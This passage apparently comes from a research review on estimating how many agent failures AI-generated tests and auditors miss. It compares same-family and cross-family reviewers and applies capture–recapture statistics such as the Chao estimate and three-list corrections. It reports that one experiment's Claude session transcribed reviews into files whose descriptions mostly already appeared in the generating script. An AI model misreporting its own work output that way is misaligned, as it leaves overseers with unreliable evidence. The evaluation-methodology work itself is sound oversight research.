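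The parts add up to more than the totals, so they are only approximate, but wrong answers in the answer key contribute by far the most. A model that puts a mistake into the key tends to repeat it when it takes the test and then gets credit for it, which is a judge's blind spot. The choice of questions, which corresponds to a generator's blind spot, contributes between a tenth and a fifth of the sum.

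If these proportions held for agents, replacing a judge from the agent's family would remove more of the bias than replacing the generator. They may not hold, because both groups used prompting methods designed to produce varied topics, which limits what a model can leave out. A generator that invents a whole market can leave out more. Both studies also measure how well a model does on its own test, which is weak evidence of how it would do on a test written by another model in its family.

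### Reviewers from inside and outside the family

Experiments with planted errors measure recall directly. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. According to the experiment's logs, the same model then planted 150 errors, five in each artifact. Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for the errors across 900 sessions. Some Claude sessions continued the conversation that had produced the artifact, and others started a new one.

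Repeated sessions by one reviewer under the same conditions had Jaccard similarities of 52 to 62%. Claude in a fresh session had a similarity of 46% with GPT-5.4 and 37% with Gemini Flash. When only Claude's context and instructions changed, the similarity was 60%. So different models found more varied errors than one model run twice. But part of the drop may be due to the models finding different numbers of errors, as Song points out. Gemini Flash found about 20% of the errors per session and Claude 27%, so their similarity couldn't have been much above 74% even if Claude had found everything that Flash did.

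The comparison that matters most to a developer is between two reviews from the same model family and two from different families. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two by Claude found 64 (42.7%). The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 22. All four reviewers were told to work from the artifact alone, without the original request.

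However, a single review by GPT-5.4 also found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. GPT-5.4 may therefore have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it came from another developer. On the 29 artifacts for which every session succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76. The difference is 4 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to +10, so the data don't show that pairing GPT-5.4 with Claude was better than using GPT-5.4 twice.

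We can safely calculate φ from Song's counts because the list of errors existed before the reviews. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. Although the models come from rival developers, they both missed the same 65 errors, and φ is 0.31. If they had missed errors independently, they would be expected to find about 96 between them, but they found 85.

The results also varied by type of work. On tutorials, every version of outside review beat every version of Claude's on F1, a score that combines the share of errors found (recall) with the share of reported errors that were real. On code, Claude in a fresh session had the highest F1, 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4, but only because it raised fewer false alarms. GPT-5.4 had higher recall on code, 40.0% against 36.7%, and recall matters more for measuring blind spots.

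Song raises most of the serious doubts about the data. The 360 Claude sessions have no raw output, because another Claude session transcribed them into files. In one run, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so Song excluded that run and regards the rest as unverified. Song also excluded 14 failed calls to outside models. In its fresh-session runs, Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline comparison uses the run with 56.

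The scoring may have disadvantaged Claude as well. A program matched reports to errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the headline run were in English. Claude also planted the errors, which could have made them more familiar or harder for it to notice.

Even with perfect data, the experiment could not have measured an origin effect, because every artifact came from Claude. Song recommends a design that varies the author, the reviewer and the context independently.

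### Shared context is not shared family

A tester that has seen how the agent produced its work may accept its mistakes more easily. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta. They collected faulty programs each model had written for standard programming tasks. For each task, they kept the fault that the fewest reference tests exposed, leaving out any that more than half exposed.

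Each model then wrote tests for its own faulty program, both in a conversation that already contained the program and in a new one that contained only the task description. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written independently caught 25%. All five models showed this gap, which ranged from 8 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 18 for GPT-4.1-mini.

The same model was both author and tester in both conditions, so the gap measures the effect of shared context, not shared family. Shared family could have affected both figures. Nobody knows whether another developer's model would have caught more or less than 25% of these faults from the same descriptions.

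Even in fresh sessions, without the conversation, adding the faulty code to the task description lowered detection by 13 points on average. Once a model had the code, the description made almost no difference, which suggests that the model relied on the code to judge what the program should do.

Konstantinou and colleagues also recorded how often a test made the faulty program behave differently from a correct one, whether or not the test expected the right answer. Tests written from the description alone were often less likely to do this than the others, yet they caught the most faults. Seeing the code apparently led the models to record the wrong result as the correct one, even when their tests triggered the failure, although the researchers didn't check the expected answers directly.

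Shared context has this effect even when another author wrote the code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) gave 11 models from six developers 318 methods containing real bugs from open-source Java projects. The models wrote more tests that treated the bug as correct behaviour, and fewer that exposed it, than they did when given the corrected methods.

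A generator that steers a simulation usually reads the agent's replies, and this exposure may lead it to see the agent's habits as normal. A study of how model family affects testing therefore has to give every generator the same material. If the developer's own generator sees the agent's instructions and past transcripts while the outside generator sees neither, any difference in their results could come from the extra context or from the shared family.

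### When the same-family tester does better

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) propose distinguishing a verifier's context independence from its model independence. A verifier has context independence if it works without the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests, and model independence if it is a different model from the builder. They registered a test of each kind before running their main experiment.

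Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, and wrote tests for them. Either the same model in a fresh session or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then wrote more tests, first from the specification alone and later with access to the program. The researchers ran all the tests on 46 versions of the services, each with one planted fault, and repeated the procedure five times per service.

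| Author of the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the builder | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh session | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh session | 85.1% |

A fresh context helped, as the new Claude session had a higher detection rate than the builder on 11 faults, a lower rate on one, and the same rate on 34. Switching to another developer's model did not help, as Claude in a fresh session did better than GPT-5.5 on 13 faults and worse on none.

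This is the strongest result in favour of a same-family tester, but it isn't evidence of a negative origin effect. Sion and April compared one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been weaker at the task. The GPT-5.5 condition also used about 70,000 tokens per run, compared with 126,000 for the Claude condition, although both had the same limit on feedback rounds.

More importantly, the researchers planted the faults in one service, and models from Mistral and Alibaba planted those in the other two. Claude's own programs passed every hidden test, so there were no builder failures to find. A blind spot shared by the Claude builder and the fresh Claude session could have appeared only as something that both neglected to test.

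The builder and the fresh Claude session shared fewer blind spots than one might fear. In the payments service, the builder correctly tied certain request keys to the user's account rather than the login session, but never tested that it had done so. Its tests missed the two related faults in all ten chances, while the fresh session's tests caught them in six. A model may include in one session what it left out in another, so a developer who runs a same-family generator once and finds nothing can't tell whether the family has a blind spot or that session omitted a test.

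The researchers later discovered that their software could not run one common form of test and had counted 282 usable tests as invalid. After they rescored the results, the fresh Claude session still led the builder by 11 faults to none and GPT-5.5 by 10 to none. The experiment did not include services built by GPT-5.5. If Claude had written the better tests for those too, the advantage would clearly be due to Claude's ability.

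### How large a crossed study would have to be

The Petri pilot already had roughly the right layout for agents. Every auditor tested every target on every seed, so many of the audits paired one lab's auditor with another lab's target. To estimate an origin effect from these audits, researchers would have to sort the failures into types, record which auditor found which type in which target, and leave out or balance the targets whose families had no auditor.

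The number of known failure types limits how small an effect such a study can detect. Suppose each generator catches about 35% of the types, and the catches of two generators on the same agent have a correlation of 0.31, as the two reviewers had in Song's experiment. With $N$ independent failure types per agent, the standard error of the origin effect is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35\times0.65\times(1-0.31)}{N}}.$$

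With 150 types per agent, the 95% confidence interval is about ±6 points, so an estimated effect of 5 points would not differ significantly from zero. Researchers would need about 670 types per agent to narrow the interval to ±3 points.

This calculation covers only the chance that a different list of failures would have given a different result. The result might also have differed with other models from the same two families, and only testing more models, not adding failures, can reduce that uncertainty.

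## Capture–recapture: estimating failures nobody has found

The crossed design can compare testers without knowing how many failure types an agent has, because the totals cancel. For the same reason, it can't show how many failures every tester missed. A developer who has found 105 failure types might release an agent that has 110 but not one that has 1,000. Ecologists have a similar problem when they can't catch every animal they want to count, so they search twice and count the animals that turn up both times.

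### Two searches of one pond

*The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains the method with frogs. A biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, bands them and lets them go. A week later she catches 62 frogs, six of which have bands. The first catch therefore seems to have included 6/62, or just under 10%, of the frogs in the pond. If 41 frogs are that share of the total, the pond holds about 424.

In general, let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the sizes of the two catches, $m$ the number of animals in both, and $N$ the unknown total. If the banded animals have mixed with the rest, their share of the second catch should be close to their share of the population, so $m/n_2\approx n_1/N$. Solving for $N$ gives the *Lincoln–Petersen estimate*:

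$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}.$$

The smaller the overlap, the larger the estimate. A small overlap also makes it unstable. With five banded frogs instead of six, the estimate would be 508, and with seven it would be 363. In small samples it is too high on average, and with no overlap it is undefined. Chapman's correction reduces these problems:

$$\hat N=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1.$$

For the frogs, this gives 377.

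When the method is applied to testing, the frogs become failure types and each catch becomes a test run. Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, explain why one inspector isn't enough. Someone who finds 60 defects may be a good inspector of a fairly sound product or a poor inspector of a bad one, and the count is the same either way. If two inspectors work independently and have catch rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ for every defect, each defect has one of four outcomes:

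| Who finds the defect | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the first inspector | $p_1(1-p_2)$ |
| Only the second inspector | $p_2(1-p_1)$ |
| Both | $p_1p_2$ |
| Neither | $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ |

Multiplying the first two probabilities and dividing by the third gives the fourth. The same calculation on the observed counts estimates how many defects nobody found. Adding the known defects gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate again.

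The estimate is also the total at which φ equals zero. In the invented marketplace, one run each of generators A and B gives an estimate of 60 × 70/30 = 140, well short of the true 200, because A's and B's finds are positively correlated.

### What the estimate assumes

**The population must not change between searches.** The agent's model, instructions and tools have to stay the same. If a developer fixes every failure from the first run before starting the second, the second run will find none of them again, and $m$ will be zero.

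Geer describes another method for this case, called removal–capture. If each search catches the same fraction of the animals still present, the second catch is smaller because the first has thinned the population. The total is then

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1^2}{n_1-n_2}.$$

In Geer's example, catches of 78 and 57 frogs imply a population of about 290. In the marketplace, generator A finds 60 failure types in its first run. If the developer fixes them without causing new failures, A can still reach 60 others and finds 30 of them in its second run. The estimated number of failure types A could reach before the fixes is 60²/(60 − 30), or 120.

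The first search must not influence the second either. A generator that is given the first search's results may avoid the failures in them, which raises the estimate, or produce variations on them, which lowers it.

The estimate also depends on matching the finds correctly. Two runs of generator A find 60 failure types each, 30 of them in common, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 120. If the people comparing the reports overlooked six of the shared types, the estimate would rise to 150.

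Gadrich and Katriel's method doesn't require matching the defects found by two inspectors. Both inspectors examine many items and report only how many defects they found in each. They both tend to report high counts for items with many defects, so the covariance of their counts can be used instead of matches. If the number of defects per item follows a Poisson distribution, the average number is the product of the inspectors' mean counts divided by that covariance. In simulations with 200 items and a true average of 10, the estimates averaged 10.25, with a standard deviation of 1.65.

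A developer could treat each simulated market as an item and count the failures in it. However, the method assumes that these counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Some markets may be far more failure-prone than others, which would raise the variance. If the variance were twice the mean, the method would estimate only half the true number of failures per market. It also counts occurrences of failures rather than distinct types.

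**At least one of the searches must be equally likely to catch every type.** The people in the marketplace meet this condition because they have a 20% chance of catching each of the 200 types. In one run they find 40 types, including 12 of the 60 that generator A found. The overlap gives their catch rate as 12/60, or 20%, and dividing 40 by 0.2 gives the correct total of 200, even though A's catch rate varies from type to type.

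With two runs of generator A, neither search satisfies the condition. The second run finds half of the types the first run found, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. But A's average catch rate over all 200 types is only 30%, because it can't catch 80 of them. Dividing the 60 finds by 50% therefore gives an estimate of 120 types instead of 200.

A confidence interval doesn't reveal this error. Berenberg and Bagrow (2018), in *Inferring the size of the causal universe*, use a version of the estimate by Webster and Kemp that has a variance formula:

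$$\sigma^2=\frac{(n_1-m+1)(n_2-m+1)(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m^2(m-1)}.$$

This version gives an estimate of 122 types (standard deviation 12) from two runs of generator A, and 206 (standard deviation 47) from A and the people. The first estimate looks much more precise, but it misses 80 types, while the second is nearly right. The standard deviation covers only random sampling error, which is small for two runs of the same generator because they overlap so much.

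### Repeated runs of one generator

With three or more runs, a developer can count how many runs found each type. Let $S$ be the number of distinct types found, $f_1$ the number found in exactly one run, and $f_2$ the number found in exactly two. The statistician Anne Chao showed that $f_1$ and $f_2$ give a lower bound on $f_0$, the number of types that no run found.

Suppose there are $t$ independent runs and type $i$ has catch rate $p_i$. The expected counts are

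$$f_0=\sum_i(1-p_i)^t,\qquad f_1=t\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{t-1},\qquad f_2=\frac{t(t-1)}{2}\sum_i p_i^2(1-p_i)^{t-2}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum in $f_1$ is at most the product of the sums in $f_0$ and $f_2$. Rearranging gives

$$f_0\ge\frac{t-1}{t}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

*Chao's estimate* adds this minimum to the number of types already found. It is exact, on average, if every type has the same catch rate, and tends to be too low if catch rates differ. A type with a catch rate of zero adds one to $f_0$ and nothing to $f_1$ or $f_2$, so it has no effect on the estimate.

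The table applies this to three runs of each generator in the marketplace, using expected values.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Types found in exactly one run | 45 | 64.2 |
| Types found in exactly two runs | 45 | 49.8 |
| Types found in all three runs | 15 | 15.4 |
| Distinct types found | 105 | 129.4 |
| Chao's estimate | 120 | 157 |
| Types within the generator's reach | 120 | 170 |
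| Types that exist | 200 | 200 |

For generator A, the estimate is 105 + (2/3)(45²/90) = 120. This equals A's reach because A catches every type within its reach at the same rate. Generator B catches some types less often than others, so its estimate is below even its reach. After ten runs, B's estimate would be 169, close to its reach of 170. With more runs, the estimate approaches the number of types the generator can find, not the total number that exist.

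Other estimators don't solve this. The first-order jackknife adds roughly one unseen type for every type found once, and gives 135 for generator A. The second-order jackknife also uses $f_2$ and gives 142.5. Both are closer to 200 only by accident, because A's counts would be the same if only 120 types existed.

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next find will be new is $f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of failures found exactly once and $n$ is the number of finds so far, including repeats. If many failures have been found only once, further searching will probably turn up new ones.

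Generator A's three runs produce 180 finds, of which 45 are types found only once, so the estimated share of new types in the next run's finds is 25%. But only 7.5 of the 60 finds expected in a fourth run would be new, or 12.5%. The estimate is always one run behind, and 25% is correct for the third run, which was expected to add 15 new types. This lag matters after three runs but would hardly matter after a thousand. After ten runs of A, the estimate would be about 0.2%, so the search would appear complete while 80 types remained unfound.

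### Inspections and penetration tests

Software engineers have used capture–recapture since the early 1990s to decide when to stop inspecting a document. Several people read the document separately and list the defects they find. If most defects appear on only one list, many more probably remain and the inspection should continue. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) describes this use and puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. The main alternative, fitting a curve to the defects found and extrapolating it, was less accurate.

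Geer recounts an influential early study (1993) by Vander Wiel and Votta, who wanted to improve design reviews at Bell Labs. Each reviewer there had to find between a fixed minimum and maximum number of faults per page. Vander Wiel and Votta simulated reviews to learn how much capture–recapture estimates suffer when their assumptions fail, because nobody can control how easy a real fault is to find or arrange enough real reviews for reliable statistics.

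Vander Wiel and Votta recommended grouping faults that are about equally easy to find and making a separate estimate for each group. Each group has to be large enough for more than one reviewer to find some of its faults. This requirement seriously limits the method's use in studying blind spots. If no generator has ever written a seller who improves an offer later, the group of failures that such sellers would expose contains no observed failures, so it has no estimate.

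*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies capture–recapture to crowdtesting, in which many workers report bugs in one program. It treats each batch of reports as a catch and predicts the total number of bugs. It also sets out the four standard models, which differ in what they allow to vary:

| | Testers equally able | Testers differ in ability |
|---|---|---|
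| All bugs equally easy to find | M0 | Mt |
| Some bugs easier than others | Mh | Mth |

Repeated runs of one generator fit Mh, because the tester stays the same while catch rates differ between failure types. Runs by several generators need Mth, which also lets catch rates differ between testers. According to a systematic review that the paper cites, the three most effective estimators in software engineering are a jackknife and a Chao estimator for Mh and a Chao estimator for Mt. None of the three allows catch rates to vary by both failure type and tester.

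Geer wanted to use the method to settle an argument about computer security. Fixing one vulnerability makes a program noticeably safer if it has six, but makes almost no difference if it has 6,000. He proposed hiring at least three teams to attack the same system independently, or three firms to analyse the same code, and estimating the total number of vulnerabilities from the overlap in their findings. In 2015 he knew of nobody who had done this for undiscovered vulnerabilities. He expected the testers' skills to vary widely, and noted that the most skilled ones don't publish what they find.

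He also suggested treating a program's history of security patches as a removal experiment. If patches keep appearing at a constant rate, there may be too many vulnerabilities for patching to deplete. The same reasoning could apply to a released agent if the number of people looking for failures stays about the same and the developer doesn't change the agent in other ways. But one patch can fix several flaws, so counting patches isn't quite the same as counting flaws.

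### Fuzzing as the discovery of species

A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing as a survey of species. Each input corresponds to an animal, and its species might be the path it takes through the program's code. A fuzzer provides far more data than an inspection, and running it longer shows whether early estimates were right.

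In one example, Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image library for a week.

| | 12 hours | 24 hours | One week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 64 million | 125 million | 973 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 | 5,392 |
| Chao's estimate of the total | about 6,370 | about 5,200 | 5,408 |
| Share of the estimated total found | 78% | 98% | 99.7% |

After a day, Chao's estimate implied that about 100 paths remained, but the fuzzer had found almost 300 more by the end of the week. Although the error is small relative to the total, it shows why the estimate is a lower bound and why "98% complete" can be too optimistic.

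The Good–Turing estimate fell from about 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after 24. Böhme uses the estimate to interpret tests that find no failures. If no input has crashed the program, every input that would crash it belongs to a species not yet seen. The chance that the next input causes a crash therefore can't exceed the chance that it belongs to a new species.

A developer could apply this to an agent by sorting all transcripts, including those without a failure, into kinds of behaviour. If none contains a failure, $f_1/n$ would estimate an upper limit on the chance that the next transcript from the same generator contains one. This estimate depends heavily on the sorting. If the developer put every transcript into a single category, "ordinary conversation", both $f_1$ and the estimated limit would be zero from the second transcript on, however likely the agent was to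 fail.

Böhme tested the estimators on six open-source programs, with ten 100-hour runs for each. For four programs, Chao's estimate came within 10% of the reference value in the first 12 hours, while the other two took 48 hours. But the reference value was itself the estimate after 100 hours, because nobody knew the true number of paths. For libxml2, an XML parsing library, the fuzzer had found about 6,700 paths after 48 hours, an estimated 67% of the total, which implies a total of roughly 9,900. When Böhme extended these runs to 800 hours, they found an average of about 10,800 paths.

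Part of the difficulty is that the estimators assume roughly constant catch rates, while AFL's change during a run because it keeps inputs that found something new and makes variations of them. In one run on the image library, the number of paths stayed near 2,000 for about 65 hours and then jumped to 2,500. Zhang and Yang's search for privacy leaks similarly used earlier transcripts to rewrite its attacks, so an estimate made before a successful rewrite could be far too low.

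Even with constant catch rates, Böhme's estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. If it never generates inputs above a certain size, the estimates leave out any flaw that needs a larger one. Böhme compares this to a net that can't trap species smaller than its mesh, and treats the limit as part of the method's definition, not as an error. The 120 in the marketplace example fall outside the estimate for the same reason.

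Researchers also haven't established how accurate these estimators are, because the true total is unknown. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, published a plan to test 12 of them. They propose to generate large artificial programs in which the number of reachable parts is known, and then check whether each estimator's 90% confidence interval contains that number. For 32 real programs, where the number is unknown, they propose to check whether each estimate stays about the same when they divide the same fuzzing time into periods of 60 minutes instead of 15.

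A developer can use the same check on a generator by grouping its runs differently. Generator A passes because its six runs give a Chao estimate of 120 whether they are counted separately or grouped into three pairs. But a generator can pass and still miss many failure types, because the check can reveal catch rates that vary or runs that influence one another, but not failure types that the generator can't reach.

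### Searches by language models

Tests of language models can report high coverage without estimating how many failures they missed. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) evaluates an automated search for vulnerabilities with six metrics, including the rate of discovery and the severity and novelty of the vulnerabilities found. Its coverage score counts how many of six preset threat categories the search triggered. A search that finds one vulnerability in each category gets the maximum score whether 10 or 10,000 others remain, and none of the six metrics estimates how many do.

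Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, do estimate how much a language model's search has missed, although they look for useful instructions rather than failures. They break prompts into short fragments, such as "no filler words", that can change how well a model performs a task. Several sources supply fragments, the main one being a language model that proposes them directly. The researchers then count how many fragments turned up once or twice and calculate Chao's estimate in a form that still works when $f_2$ is zero:

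$$\hat N=S+\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}.$$

For the same task, the estimated number of fragments was 337 when the small model Qwen3-8B proposed them and 1,061 when a frontier model did, so the threefold difference came from the proposer. A developer who had tried only Qwen3-8B could easily have mistaken 337 for a property of the task. Spangher and colleagues state that their estimates are conditional on the chosen sources and cover only what those sources have yet to produce.

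The estimates were also unstable. The estimate of 337 came from three batches of 60 proposals, and leaving out one batch at a time gave totals between 159 and 498. The rule for matching fragments had an even larger effect. When fragments had to share at least half their words to count as the same, nearly every one was unique and the search showed no sign of running out of new ones. Lowering the threshold to a quarter gave limited totals from the same data, from about 191 for one task to about 550 for another.

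Berenberg and Bagrow had similar trouble with precision when they applied capture–recapture to short texts that people had written about causes and effects. They treated two descriptions as the same if a language-processing model rated them as nearly identical. They estimated that the existing collections contained 0.198% (± 0.174 percentage points) of all the cause-and-effect links that people hold. The uncertainty was almost as large as the estimate because there was so little overlap.

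A count of unseen items also doesn't show how much they matter. On four of the five tasks Spangher and colleagues checked, fragments found only once improved performance more than fragments found at least three times. On one task, the average gain was 2.7 percentage points for fragments found once and 0.4 for those found at least three times. If agent failures followed the same pattern, the rare types a generator had not yet found might be worse than the common types it had found.

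No study appears to have applied capture–recapture to scenario generators for agents. Petri's pilot had five auditors, one more than the minimum for inspections, so its transcripts could supply the data once someone sorted the failures into types. Because the auditors differed in ability and some failures were harder to find than others, the estimate would need the Mth model.

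## How shared origin biases capture–recapture, and what can be corrected

Capture–recapture treats a large overlap between two searches as a sign that few failures remain. But related generators also overlap because they find the same easy failures. The overlap looks the same either way, so the method underestimates the number of failures.

In the invented marketplace, generators A and B share 30 finds, which gives an estimate of 140 failure types when there are 200. Pairing A with the people gives the correct total.

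### The size of the bias

Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the two testers' recalls and $c$ the covariance between their catches across all $N$ failure types. The expected overlap is $N(R_1R_2+c)$, so the estimate is about

$$\hat N\approx\frac{N}{1+c/(R_1R_2)}.$$

For generators A and B, $R_1R_2 = 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105$ and $c = 0.15 − 0.105 = 0.045$, so the estimate is 200/1.43, or 140. The covariance of two testers' catches equals the covariance of their misses, so whatever makes two models miss the same failures also lowers the estimate.

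Pairing generators from different model families may not reduce the bias much. If two generators each caught half of all types, and their misses were as correlated as the errors of Bugaud's vision-language models, the capture–recapture estimate would be 60% of the true total for a same-family pair and 65% for a cross-family pair.

Song's experiment used 150 planted errors, so a capture–recapture estimate can be checked against the known total. Claude found 56 of them and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, which gives an estimate of 102. The variance formula that Berenberg and Bagrow use puts the 95% interval at roughly 89 to 119, so a developer would have been confident in a figure that was a third too low. The doubts about Song's data apply here too.

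The students who looked for planted faults in railway-signalling programs provide another check. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues reported how often, on average, one student missed a fault and how often two students both missed it. These averages imply the following estimates.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| A code reader and a test runner | 7.9 | 9.2 |
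| Faults actually planted | 8 | 8 |

Two students using the same method would underestimate the total number of faults in each program. Mixing the methods nearly removes the bias for Program 1 but produces an overestimate for Program 2, where code readers and test runners tended to find different faults.

Epidemiologists have long known about this problem. In *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) give the example of cancer registries that combine death certificates with hospital records. Both sources are more likely to include severe cases, so they overlap more than independent sources would, and the estimated total is too low. Two clinics that serve separate districts share few patients however many cases there are, so the estimate is too high. Sun and colleagues also cite Hook and Regal's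 observation that a case recorded by one source is usually more likely than average to appear in another, which makes underestimates more common than overestimates.

The same doubt applies to Berenberg and Bagrow's estimate that people hold about 10.2 million cause-and-effect links. They treated the existing collections as independent samples. If contributors to every collection tended to start with familiar causes, the true number is higher.

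### Reading the gap between estimates

The ratio of an estimate from unrelated testers to one from related testers measures how much the related testers overlap. In the marketplace, this ratio is 200/140, or 1.43, so A and B share 43% more finds than they would if their catches were independent (30 instead of 21).

This ratio includes everything that A and B have in common, and they come from different families. To isolate the effect of family, a developer needs a third estimate. Suppose A has a sibling, another model from its family with the same catch rates. Pairing A with its sibling would give 120, the same as two runs of A. The difference between 120 and 140 then reflects the shared family, and the difference between 140 and 200 reflects weaknesses that both families have. As in the crossed design, this reading is valid only if B is as able as the sibling.

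The gap of 60 types can easily be due to chance. By the same variance formula, the standard deviation is about 15 for the estimate from A and B, and 47 for the estimate from A and the people. If the two errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of about 50, which is only slightly smaller than the gap itself. Five times as much human testing would reduce the standard deviation of the second estimate from 47 to 16, so people's time is the main constraint on measuring the gap.

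The gap is also too small if the people favour the same easy failures as the generators. If the people caught 40% of the 120 common types instead of 20%, pairing the people with A would give an estimate of 160. The gap would shrink from 60 types to 20, although A and B had not changed.

People who specialize in what generators miss cause the opposite error. Suppose they caught A's 120 types at a rate of 10% and the other 80 at 35%. They would still find 40 types, but only six that A also found, and the estimate would be 400. A developer might have good reasons to ask people to look for unusual failures, but then can't treat what they find as a neutral sample.

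Matching errors can also create a gap, because people and models describe failures differently. Whoever compares the lists may miss matches between a person's report and a generator's more often than matches between two generators' reports. Missing three of the 12 types that A and the people share would raise the estimate from 200 to 267.

### A correction with three lists

With three lists, a developer can estimate how strongly two of them depend on each other. The table sorts the marketplace's failure types by which of A, B and the people found them in one run each.

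| | People found it | People missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Both generators found it | 6 | 24 |
| Only A found it | 6 | 24 |
| Only B found it | 8 | 32 |
| Neither generator found it | 20 | unknown |

For the 40 types in the left column, the developer knows all four counts, including the 20 that both generators missed. The *odds ratio* summarizes how strongly A's and B's catches go together. It multiplies the counts where the generators agree and divides by the product of the counts where they disagree:

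$$\frac{6\times20}{6\times8}=2.5.$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean the catches were independent. The correction assumes the odds ratio is also 2.5 in the right column. The unknown count $x$ must then satisfy 24$x$/(24 × 32) = 2.5, so $x$ = 80. Adding the 120 observed types gives 200, the true total.

In general, write $n_{110}$ for the number of types found by A and B but not by the people, and label the other counts in the same way. The estimated number that nobody found is

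$$\hat n_{000}=\frac{n_{111}\,n_{100}\,n_{010}\,n_{001}}{n_{110}\,n_{101}\,n_{011}}=\frac{6\times24\times32\times20}{24\times6\times8}=80.$$

Statisticians usually derive this from a *log-linear model*, an approach that *drpop* (2021) credits to Fienberg's work of 1972. In this model, the logarithm of each expected count is the sum of a constant, a term for each list, a term for each pair of lists and a term for all three. That makes eight unknown terms, but the developer has only seven counts. Setting the three-way term to zero leaves seven unknowns, and the formula above follows. The two lists in any pair may depend on each other, provided that their odds ratio is the same whether or not the third list contains the type.

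In this example, pairing the people with either generator already gives 200, so the third list adds nothing. A third list helps when the people also find some types more easily than others. If they catch 40% of the 120 common types, the pairs give estimates of 140, 160 and 172, while the three-list estimate is 174, which is closer to 200 but still too low.

The correction also fails if people have trouble finding the types that both generators miss. If they catch 10% of the last 30 types instead of 20%, they find 17 types that the generators missed, not 20. The estimate of unseen types then falls from 80 to 68, and the estimated total from 200 to 185, although the true number unseen has risen to 83.

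A third generator is a poor substitute for the people. If A's sibling replaces them, the three lists contain 115 types and the formula adds only 25, for an estimated total of 140, the same as with A and B alone. B catches only 10 of the 80 types that A and its sibling can't reach, so the lists contain too little information about those types to correct the estimate.

Estimating the dependence also makes the result less precise. The standard error of the logarithm of the unseen count is roughly the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the seven counts. In the marketplace, this is 0.79, and the 95% interval for the total runs from about 140 to 500.

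Sun and colleagues show the same trade-off with real data. They used three lists to estimate how many people in Brussels inject drugs. One list came from a fieldwork study, one from the records of two drug treatment centres, and one from the records of a crisis centre with a shelter. Together, the lists contained 306 different people.

| Lists used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork and treatment centres | 553 | 463–679 |
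| Fieldwork and crisis centre | 272 | 241–313 |
| Treatment centres and crisis centre | 376 | 312–467 |
| All three, assumed independent | 439 | 397–490 |
| All three, no three-way interaction | 880 | 505–1,835 |

The estimate of 272 must be wrong, because it is lower than the number of people already on the lists. A developer can make the same check. If the total number of failures estimated from two generators' overlap is lower than the number all the testers together have found, the two generators are probably finding the same easy failures.

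A common way to choose among models with different dependence terms is to pick the one with the lowest BIC, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra terms. Sun and colleagues warn against this because it favours simple models that may leave out real dependence. In their simulations, the selected model's nominal 95% intervals contained the true total about 80% of the time at best. For the Brussels data, this method selects a model that drops one of the pairwise terms and estimates a total of 688 people.

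### Using the features of each failure

Some newer estimators resemble Vander Wiel and Votta's grouping of faults by how easy they are to find. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) assumes that two lists are independent among members with the same recorded features, such as age or location. When the features are simple categories, this amounts to adding up separate Lincoln–Petersen estimates for each category. When there are many features, machine learning can estimate how the chance of appearing on each list varies with them.

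Other researchers have extended this approach. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) combines recorded features with a log-linear model for more than two lists. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) handles records with missing features and applies the method to deaths in the Gaza conflict.

For agents, the features might be the kind of market, the number of participants or the tool that the agent misused. Suppose the developer could separate the marketplace's 120 common types from the other 80. Among the common types, A and B find 60 each and share 30, so the estimate is 120, which is correct. Among the other 80, B finds 10 and A finds none, so there is no overlap and the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is undefined.

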